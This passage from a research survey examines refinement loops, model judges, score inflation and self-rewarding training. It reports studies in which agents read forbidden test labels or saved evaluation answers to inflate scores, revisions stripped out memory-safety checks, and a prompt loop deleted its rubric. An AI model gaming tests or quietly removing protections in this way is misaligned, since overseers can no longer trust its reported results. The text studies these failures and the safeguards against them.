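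Asking the agents to review their own work had no visible effect on hacking either, similar to intrinsic self-correction. In a further test, agents had to record whether each experiment was valid and briefly say why. The judges found hacking in 40 of 71 runs with this requirement (56.3%) and 35 of 63 without it (55.6%).

Prasad and colleagues report that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in most of the runs where both judges found hacking. Their measure of awareness includes agents that only described the shortcut as a successful strategy, which doesn't show that they saw a problem with it. Awareness was much less common when counting only agents that questioned whether the shortcut was valid and submitted it anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned it in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it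 in 34.7%.

Hacking became less frequent as the datasets grew, from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. More data makes the real pattern easier to learn, so this fits the idea that an exploit is less likely when honest work is easier. But the group task did not follow the trend, and the coin-flip task had the lowest rate (16.3%) even though honest work could achieve nothing there. Agents did not need to reach a particular score in these tasks, so they could give up on a hopeless task instead of searching for an exploit.

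The rate for the coin-flip task also leaves out some rule-breaking. Agents often read the forbidden test labels to compare candidate programs, but the judges were told not to count this if the final program did not use the leak and did no better than chance on hidden data. The benchmark as a whole shows that agents often raise a score by means that don't carry over to new data, but it doesn't show how much the repeated feedback contributes, because it has no comparison with agents that get only one attempt.

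### Side effects over rounds of code revision

One measured side effect is that tweets grew more toxic as a loop refined them for engagement, although Pan and colleagues note that the experiment relied on simulated humans. Similarly, a program can pass every test of what it should do and still be open to attack.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which neither software tools nor experts had found any vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times under four kinds of instruction, which produced 400 versions. The average number of vulnerabilities was 2.1 in the first versions and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, requests for efficiency to 124, general requests for improvement to 67, and requests for better security to 38.

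One of their examples shows the cause. GPT-4o had to make a memory function faster, and in the first round it removed the checks that stop the program from writing outside its allotted memory. The instruction did not include a requirement to keep those checks. It may still have been a reasonable measure of speed, since the program may well have become faster.

The 38 vulnerabilities that appeared after requests for better security are a different problem, because the programs had no known flaws. The model was looking for faults that probably weren't there, as GPT-3.5 did when prompted to find problems with its correct answers. It sometimes replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that did not work well together.

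Shukla and colleagues also report that critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. The original programs had none, so the increase must be relative to a later version. In each round, the model received only its previous code and another request, without scores or test results. The study is therefore evidence that repeated revision can cause side effects, but it doesn't test whether external feedback causes them. New features also add code, which creates more places for flaws, and the number of vulnerabilities did rise with the code's complexity.

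Adding the neglected quality to the feedback, an obvious remedy, can increase the damage that goes undetected. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a scanner, a program that searches code for known patterns of vulnerability. Without the scanner, 43.7% of 96 GPT-4o loops had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. They then used the scanner to reject any revision that added a vulnerability it could detect. This raised the rate of hidden damage, meaning the loss or weakening of a protection that the scanner does not detect, such as the deletion of a function that validates input, from 12.5% to 20.8%.

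As in Xu and colleagues' translation loop, revisions that pass the filter can still have flaws it does not detect. This would explain an increase in hidden damage only if the rejections also pushed the model towards such revisions. The count of hidden problems is also open to doubt because it came from a language model's review of the code.

Chen and colleagues reduced hidden damage to 2.1% with a stricter system, which first lists the functions and checks that matter for security and then rejects any revision that removes them. It also runs tests, limits the size of each change, and keeps the old program if repeated attempts fail. Rejecting changes easily prevents damage, so such a system is useful only if it still accepts enough improvements, which the researchers say it does.

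Other results show that revision can improve security. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports on five code models. Roughly a quarter to a third of their first programs contained vulnerabilities, and three rounds of reflection improved the results by 6.0, 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points. The break-even rule explains much of the difference from Shukla and colleagues' study. These models had many flawed programs to repair, while GPT-4o started with programs that had no known flaws, so its results could only stay level or get worse. The improvements were measured only with a scanner, which could have missed hidden damage of the kind that Chen and colleagues describe.

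### A field report from working systems

Experiments with planted flaws can't show how often such flaws arise by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives real examples from a company's systems for reviewing contracts, legal compliance and code. Its author, Wahi, is an engineer who ran the systems for several months. In these systems, one model rewrites another model's prompt, and the loop keeps the best-scoring version.

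In one case, a model rated code quality from 1 to 5, and the loop revised the model's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The average error was 0.96 points. One revision replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the model's output no longer contained any ratings. The software that read the output silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The error fell to 0.92, and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric as the best one.

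A constant guess can beat an informative judge in this way because average error does not measure whether a judge can tell good code from bad. Suppose four programs deserve ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1. A judge that always gives 3 is useless but has an average error of only 0.5. Subtracting one point from each of the first judge's ratings would correct them, but the loop did not measure ranking, so its scoring did not favor that judge.

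Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also lists the incident among the rejections by automatic checks, so it is not quite clear which caught it. If a person did, the incident is weak evidence of how well the automatic checks would have worked.

In another case, agents with access to files found the saved results of earlier evaluations, which contained the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tests. When Wahi ran the same system without those files or any other tools, it scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). The cheating was revealed when the agents passed a test that was impossible to pass honestly, because it mistakenly required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Wahi now includes such tests deliberately, so that a perfect score indicates cheating.

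Wrong labels can do lasting damage when a loop optimises against them. In one case, a software error labelled a contract "compliant" even though it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, but the loop treated this as a mistake and removed the tax rules from the prompt to improve agreement with the label. The revised prompt would have affected every later contract. This is the same failure as in the experiment with swapped test outputs, although the error here was accidental.

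Wahi rewrote the code judge's rubric over four rounds with no gain, then in the next round asked the judge to write its reasons before its score. Exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, or from 23 to 28 matches out of 54 sets of code. The original rubric had produced 25 matches, so the whole effort added only three. Giving reasons first may still help, as Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 also suggest, but the differences here are too small to establish it.

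Wahi proposes that automatic checks should be able to overrule a model's approval. In about 50 rounds of prompt revision, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, after a model reviewer had approved them. A reviewer that only reads a revised prompt evidently can't always predict how it will perform. However, the checks depend on correct labels, and they would not have prevented the removal of the tax rules, since removing them improved the score.

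The report has clear limits, most of which Wahi acknowledges. The test sets contained 9 to 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. All the models belonged to one family, and the systems are not public. People rated only 15 of the 54 sets of code, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the rest. The examples show that these failures occur in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

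The largest set of tests provides the best evidence of real improvement. Performance rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that the loop used and by 10.5 points on 19 cases that it did not. The second gain amounts to only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case.

### Why capability has different effects

In the checklist experiment, more capable models gamed the task more often and after fewer attempts. In the essay study, GPT-4's scores for its own edits diverged less from the human ratings than GPT-3.5's did. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking, but leave testing this to later work.

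The two results are compatible because greater capability can help both the generator and the judge. The checklist reward followed a fixed rule, so a more capable model could exploit it better without facing a better judge. No model could earn the reward honestly, so greater ability could raise the score only through gaming. In the essay study, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may have improved both the judge's understanding of the rubric and the author's writing, and either change could narrow the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.

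The studies also differ in what they measure, since one counts the loops that end in a false report and the other compares average scores. Both comparisons are narrow, with two models in the essay study and only 32 loops for each of the o1 models.

In the programming experiment, all the models received feedback from the same kind of faulty tests, and the stronger models did not always hack more. GPT-5 wrote the best programs and lost the smallest share of them by the last round, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second best and lost the largest share. GPT-5 still lost some programs, but it recovered much of its loss whenever a good test exposed the change. How a model weighs new feedback against what it has already worked out may matter as much as its general ability.

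Prasad and colleagues' results show no simple order either. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked somewhat more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro somewhat less often than Gemini 3 Flash, but both differences are within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5's rate was low mostly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

Pan and colleagues always used the same model as generator and judge, so their study cannot show whether GPT-4 did better as a generator or as a judge. Researchers could separate these two effects of capability by pairing generators of different strengths with the same judge, and then pairing one generator with judges of different strengths.

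## What theory says a model can gain from judging itself

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the question of why a model that can recognise the right answer didn't give it in the first place, since the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict on it. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the reasoning tests.) A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that a model cannot create information by training on its own output, so self-review adds nothing to what the model knows about the world.

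Self-review adds computation. In a SAT problem with 19 variables and 40 conditions, the conditions contain all the information needed to find a solution. Finding one could still mean trying up to 2¹⁹ = 524,288 assignments, while checking one takes at most 40 short steps. A model that finds a solution in one attempt out of 20, but checks reliably, needs 20 attempts on average to get an answer it can trust. Stav and colleagues saw the largest gains from revision on this kind of task. A question about who won a local election in 1911 is different, because a model that doesn't remember the name has no conditions to check a guess against.

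### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the idea that checking is easier than solving into a measurable quantity. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from generator f. A judge g scores these answers, and the scores determine how much weight each one gets. In the simplest case, answers below a threshold get no weight. If f[g] stands for the reweighted answers, the generation-verification gap is

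gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

For a single question and a judge that only accepts or rejects, this is easy to work out. Suppose a share a of the generator's answers is right, and the judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability u. Then

gap = a(1 − a)(t − u) / (at + (1 − a)u).

If 60% of answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. Filtering raises accuracy whenever the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, even when most answers are already right. It can therefore work with a weaker judge than revision, which by the break-even rule can lower accuracy even when the judge is better than chance. But filtering can't help with questions that the generator always gets wrong, because there are no right answers to accept.

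A generator with 99% accuracy can have a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. They measured both gaps on Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained for chat. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The judging methods included the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and a score from 1 to 10 that the model gave after some reasoning.

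On maths problems, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap, although the paper also lists a gap of 3.4 points for the smallest Qwen-2 model with one method. With the 1-to-10 scores, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the absolute gap did not. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the absolute gap was only 2.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the method. When Song and colleagues varied the judge and the generator separately, the gap grew with a larger judge and shrank with a larger generator, whose errors are harder to detect. This supports the idea that greater capability can have opposite effects in the two roles.

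The type of task mattered as much as size. On 3,610 factual questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the next largest model gained nothing. Checking a completed sudoku is easy for a person or a short program, but apparently not for these smaller models.

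Song and colleagues also trained four Qwen-1.5 models repeatedly on the grade-school maths answers that the models had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The two smaller models improved in the first round partly because they learned the required answer format. Training also made the answers less varied. The chance that at least one of k attempts was right (pass@k) rose for small k but fell for large k, perhaps because the models rejected answers that were rare but correct.

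### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues propose that such training is a form of sharpening, which they define as any process that shifts a model towards answers it already gives a high "self-reward". The self-reward can be the model's own verdict on an answer, but their theory uses the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

A model may not produce its most likely answer, because it writes one piece at a time. Suppose it starts with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. It starts with "B" the other 40% of the time and then continues the same way in 90% of cases, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely piece at each step leads to "A", although the most likely complete answer starts with "B". Finding the most likely answer is intractable in the worst case, but calculating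 the probability of a given answer is easy, just as a solution to a SAT problem can be hard to find but is easy to check.

Let y*(x) be the most likely answer to question x under the original model. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of questions. One way to get there is to draw N answers per question, keep the most likely one, and fine-tune on the results. How many draws this takes depends on the coverage

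C = average over questions of 1 / (original probability of y*(x)).

If the most likely answer has a probability of 2% on every question, C is 50, and 50 draws still miss that answer 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The main result is that the total number of draws needed grows at most in proportion to C/(δε²), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the variety of models that training can produce. For a fixed δ, no method that draws the same number of answers for every question and reads off their probabilities can do much better in the worst case. A variant that adapts the number of draws to each question can do better, because the number it needs grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid the dependence on C in some settings, if the best answer is clearly more likely than the runner-up.

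The theorem assumes that fine-tuning can reproduce the distribution of the selected answers. It also needs a manageable C, which is a strong requirement for long answers because any exact wording has a tiny probability. Another version in the paper accepts nearly optimal answers and requires less coverage. Most importantly, the theorem is about reaching the most likely answer, and whether that answer is correct has to be tested empirically.

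In the experiments, the most likely of 50 answers beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task. It did not always beat an answer built by choosing the most likely token at each step. One model's probabilities predicted correctness poorly, and GPT-3.5's most likely maths answers were often short and left out useful reasoning. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then gave relative gains in accuracy of between 2% and 19% in four combinations. These figures probably overstate the typical gain somewhat, since the researchers chose combinations where selection had worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

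Self-consistency is also a form of sharpening, in which the self-reward is the total probability of all solutions that reach the same final answer. In the experiments, this self-reward generally helped more than the probability of a single solution. However, it lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gets such a question right 40% of the time, perfect sharpening reduces its accuracy on that question to zero. Across a set of questions, perfect sharpening by vote can raise accuracy only to the share of questions on which the original model's most common answer is right. The loss of correct but less common answers would also explain why pass@k can fall for large k while single attempts improve.

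### A model of score inflation

Neither account covers how far to trust the judge's scores after selection. Suppose the judge's score is S = Q + E, where Q is the answer's true quality, E is the judge's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge is then unbiased, since its errors average zero.

If we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, its expected score is about 2.5, because the largest of 16 standard normal values is about 1.77 on average and S has a standard deviation of √2. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in S, so on average only half of that score, about 1.25, is quality, and the other half is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated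 the item's value.

A second judge scores the selected answer as Q + E′, where E′ is the second judge's error. If E′ has the same variance as the first judge's error and a correlation of c with it, the second judge's expected score is 1.25 + 1.25c. The table shows how this score changes with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | First judge's score | True quality (also the second judge's score if c = 0) | Second judge's score if c = 0.5 |
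|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

The inflation in a second judge's scores ranges from none, if its errors are independent of the first judge's, to the full amount, if its errors are the same. The essay judge without the history had the same weights, but its scores stayed close to the human ones, as if its c were near zero. Scoring an answer again with the same judge removes only errors that vary randomly between readings. A consistent weakness, such as a preference for long answers, will affect both scores.

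Selection also improves when judges make independent errors. If two judges with c = 0 each score the 16 answers and the answer with the highest average score is selected, the expected quality rises from 1.25 to 1.44. Song and colleagues found something similar when the same model judged answers by different methods, which gave only weakly correlated scores. For the largest Qwen-2 model, accepting only answers that passed all three methods raised the gap to 3.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 for any one method. A model can therefore be a somewhat independent second judge of its own work if it changes how it judges.

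### When more selection makes things worse

In this model, inflation grows without limit but quality never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for normal errors of any size. The expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)),

when both averages are zero, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. A real decline requires something else.

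The judge's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quality of −2 but exploits a flaw in the judge and gets a score of 10. Among 16 candidates, such an answer rarely appears, and the expected quality of the selected answer is 1.20. With 100 candidates, expected quality rises to 1.41, but with 1,000 it drops to −0.42, worse than choosing at random. If the exploiting answers were no worse than the average answer, quality would fall only to the average. Khalaf and colleagues cite related work that found reinforcement learning with heavy-tailed errors can end in reward hacking despite a penalty for moving away from the original model.

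Candidates can also get worse, because a refinement loop edits the draft it has selected instead of drawing from a fixed pool. An edit that removes a safety check or adds an invented anecdote can lower the quality of every later draft.

Gao and colleagues measured such declines. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

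best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain per unit of distance and β how quickly the gains turn into losses. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held up in tests with up to 60,000.

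Larger proxies and more training labels led to better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, although the paper compared only two sizes. The paper attributes the decline in gold scores mainly to answers that differ from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. These results measure only disagreement between the proxy and gold models, so they exclude errors that both share.

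The pattern also appears outside training with a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. For selection without training, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school maths rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Subtracting an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty from each score removed the decline.

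Khalaf and colleagues aim to show that such a pattern is inevitable for best-of-n and similar methods. But they state a weaker theorem, that average quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, which allows quality to keep rising. Even this claim is too strong as stated. Suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good answer is 41% with one candidate, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 95% with 300, so average quality changes direction twice. The claim does hold for best-of-n if quality rises and falls at most once as the score increases.

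They advise stopping near the peak or favouring high scores less strongly. But finding the peak requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, and the judge's own scores can't provide that. Measuring distance from the original model can't replace this sample either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for the same effect, and Wahi notes that a small change can be enough to reach an exploit that is already close to the model's usual behaviour.

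### Predictions for self-judging training

These results lead to several predictions about training in which a model's own judgements provide the reward or select the data. Most of the theory assumes a fixed judge, so the predictions are less certain when the judge changes along with the generator.

1. Training should help most where the model can check answers better than it can produce them, as with maths or puzzles within its ability. It should add little on factual recall. A large gain in recall that isn't due to answer format or new data would count against this.

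2. Without new information, gains should level off after a few rounds. Accuracy on a single attempt should approach what the original model could reach by voting or by selecting among many answers, and pass@k should fall for large k. Steady gains well beyond that level would mean that training does more than sharpen.

3. The model's own scores should rise more than its true quality. Another judge should see part of this inflation, depending on how far its errors match the first judge's. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless their errors are known to differ.

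4. True quality may keep rising, level off or fall. A fall is more likely with longer or stronger optimisation, especially when the model can find outputs that the judge badly overrates.

5. A test of the judge before training should be a poor guide to how training will end. The exploit in the example above affects one answer in 1,000, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also warn that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in selection or reinforcement learning.

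6. Fresh outside labels should delay or reduce a decline. If training covers a distance d in k stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels at each stage, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. New labels from the model itself shouldn't bring the same benefit, because they can repeat the errors that the previous stage exploited.

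## Training on a model's own judgements alone

In self-judging training, as in a refinement loop, a model produces answers and judges them. These judgements then determine how the model's weights change.

### From a verdict to an update

One common version uses a majority vote as the judge, so it doesn't require known correct answers. The model samples several answers to each question in a batch, and a program finds the most common final answer to each question. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model moves on to the next batch.

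Suppose that eight sampled answers to a question are 12 (five times), 15 (twice) and 10 (once). The average reward is 5/8, so each answer of 12 is 0.375 above average and each of the others is 0.625 below. The weights change in proportion to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to yᵢ for question x. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that would increase this probability fastest. If the right answer is 15, this update makes it less likely. If all eight answers agree, every difference from the average is zero and the question has no effect.

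In another version, the model scores each answer against a written rubric. For each question, direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

The judge makes the same kinds of errors as in refinement loops, and repeatedly selecting for high scores still favours answers that it overrates. But training discards the context after each answer, so a judge that sees only the question and the answer can't be swayed by earlier drafts and comments, as the essay judge seems to have been.

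The other difference is that the changes persist and affect other questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how much of the change in a model's output on a question came from training on that question. For two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, the share was below 0.4%, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. A wrong verdict therefore has very little effect on the answer it concerns, but it also changes the model's answers to other questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that shortcuts learned on one task can spread to others, and that a judge and a generator that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots.

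### An early success with a model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the version with a rubric. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an older model, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, producing their first model, M1. For each new instruction, M1 wrote four answers and scored each one three times from 0 to 5. They then trained M1 on 3,964 pairs of its highest- and lowest-scored answers to produce M2, and repeated the process with M2 to produce M3.

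GPT-4 compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. It preferred M1's answers 9.9% of the time, M2's 15.4% and M3's 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, but on only 50 instructions. They reported that each model had a larger advantage over a baseline than the previous model did.

The average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and judges often favour longer answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a rerun of the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a control on length. The win rate rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds, while the average length stayed near 2,000 characters, so longer answers do not fully explain the gains. The last round added only 0.6 points, which fits the prediction that such training levels off.

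Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3, and accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. They attribute the weak results in reasoning to the training instructions, few of which required reasoning. The judge may also have been too weak to check solutions, like most of the smallest models in Song and colleagues' tests.

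M3 also agreed with people slightly more often than M1 did on which of two answers was better (81.7% of cases, compared with 78.7%). But training on the scoring examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings, had already raised this figure from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement in judging came from outside information.

Yuan and colleagues also had outside help in deciding when to stop training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare the copies. If the model had begun to exploit its own judgement, these comparisons might have led them to stop before the damage showed. They say they did not establish whether reward hacking can occur in their method.

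### Rewards for agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the majority-vote version for much longer and tracked both the vote-based reward and accuracy on separate tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of maths problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 answers per problem. At its best, the model roughly doubled its original accuracy on competition problems outside the training data. On two of the collections, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

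With voting on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had seen only 6,400 to 9,600 problems by then, less than one full pass through the collection. On an easier collection of 12,000 problems, the collapse came after more than two full passes. When the model trained on DAPO with the correct answers, accuracy kept improving slowly. The best accuracy with voting was about 75% of the final accuracy with correct answers.

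As accuracy collapsed, the vote-based reward and the distance from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Thirty-two identical answers always agree, so they all get the maximum reward of 1, whatever the question. The jump can be detected without knowing the correct answers, but it came with the collapse and so gave little advance warning.

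*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two similar examples from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. After 846 steps, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The model could evidently still solve both problems, but its reward depended only on whether its final answers matched one another. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the performance of three Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-3B, fell sharply under majority-vote training on maths problems.

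*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that, on a single question, training on majority votes pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, even when that answer is wrong. This is the sharpening that Huang, Block and colleagues describe. Giving the same answer to every question is a further failure. Before training, 0 was presumably not the most likely answer to the sucrose question, so the model must have learned from other questions that answering 0 is rewarded.

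Shafayat and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require correct answers. In the first, the original model voted once on every problem, and those votes served as fixed labels throughout training. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. A constant answer would match few of the fixed labels, so the model could no longer raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. The result suggests that the collapse depends on the judge changing along with the generator.

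The second remedy was to train only on the third of DAPO problems where the original model's votes agreed most. After three passes over these problems, accuracy had not collapsed and was close to what training with correct answers achieved on all of DAPO. But three passes over a third of the problems take about as many steps as one pass over all of them, roughly 1,090. The model got well past the earlier turning point, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen with much longer training.

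Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, then tested it on the same problems. Its answers to each problem soon became identical across attempts, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training stopped by itself, since unanimous answers don't change the weights. A large collection keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers still differ, and one way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

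### Rewards for confidence

The reward can also come from the model's confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards (2025)* calls this reinforcement learning from internal feedback, and measures confidence by how far the model's predictions for the next token are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For an answer y with |y| tokens, this "self-certainty" is

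(1/|y|) Σ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎)),

where U is the uniform distribution, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the sum runs over the tokens. A model can raise this reward without limit by becoming more certain, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with two others. One of these rewards low entropy, which means that the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems, with 128 problems per step and eight answers to each. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

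| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, low token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, low token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
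| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a rise until about step 20 and a decline afterwards. That describes the first two rows well, but no single turning point fits all the results. Qwen3-4B peaked around step 60 with the entropy reward and never improved with self-certainty. The model with special training in maths was still improving at step 80, and the one already trained to follow instructions got worse from the start.

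For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers separated mathematical errors from answers in the wrong format, which the test also counts as wrong. The counts below cover nearly all of the 500 problems.

| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The whole gain in the first 20 steps came from format. The model scored 28 more points on the test while solving two fewer problems. By step 40, it was solving 30 fewer problems than at the start, but the test score didn't show this loss because it had only fallen back to its starting level. (The paper gives the number of problems solved at step 40 as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers.)

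The published transcripts suggest a reason for both the rise and the fall. Asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found −13x + 3, which is correct. It then considered writing this as 3 − 13x, kept checking, and ran out of space before giving an answer. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it made a mistake when adding up the terms, didn't check, and answered −5x + 3. Words such as "wait" and "but" became less frequent during training with self-certainty. As in the experiment where Kim and colleagues blocked such words, some doubt seems to be useful, but before training this model expressed too much to finish its answer in the space it had.

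Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's starting entropy determines whether this training helps. They mixed the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-following version and found gains only in the mixtures with higher entropy. The mixtures probably also differed in how well they followed the answer format, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy.

Both this study and the one with majority votes included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but the penalty did not prevent the declines.

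### When wrong votes do little harm

Majority-vote training sometimes turns a wrong majority into a right one, which it could not do if it only strengthened each question's most common answer. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, this happened on test problems about three times as often as new samples alone would produce. They also cite Zuo and colleagues' TTRL experiment, in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, single answers were more accurate than the original model's votes had been. Sharpening each question separately could not achieve this, although better formatting may explain part of the gain.

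Wilson and colleagues explain this by how the updates add up. Let G be the total update from a batch with correct labels. The update from majority votes is then

(1 − β)G + E,

where β is the share of the correct update that is lost and E is the part that points in an unrelated direction. Suppose that 100 questions have wrong votes and each contributes an error of length 1 to E. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and their sum has a length of about 10. If they all point the same way, the length is 100. What matters most is therefore whether the errors are alike, and less how many there are.

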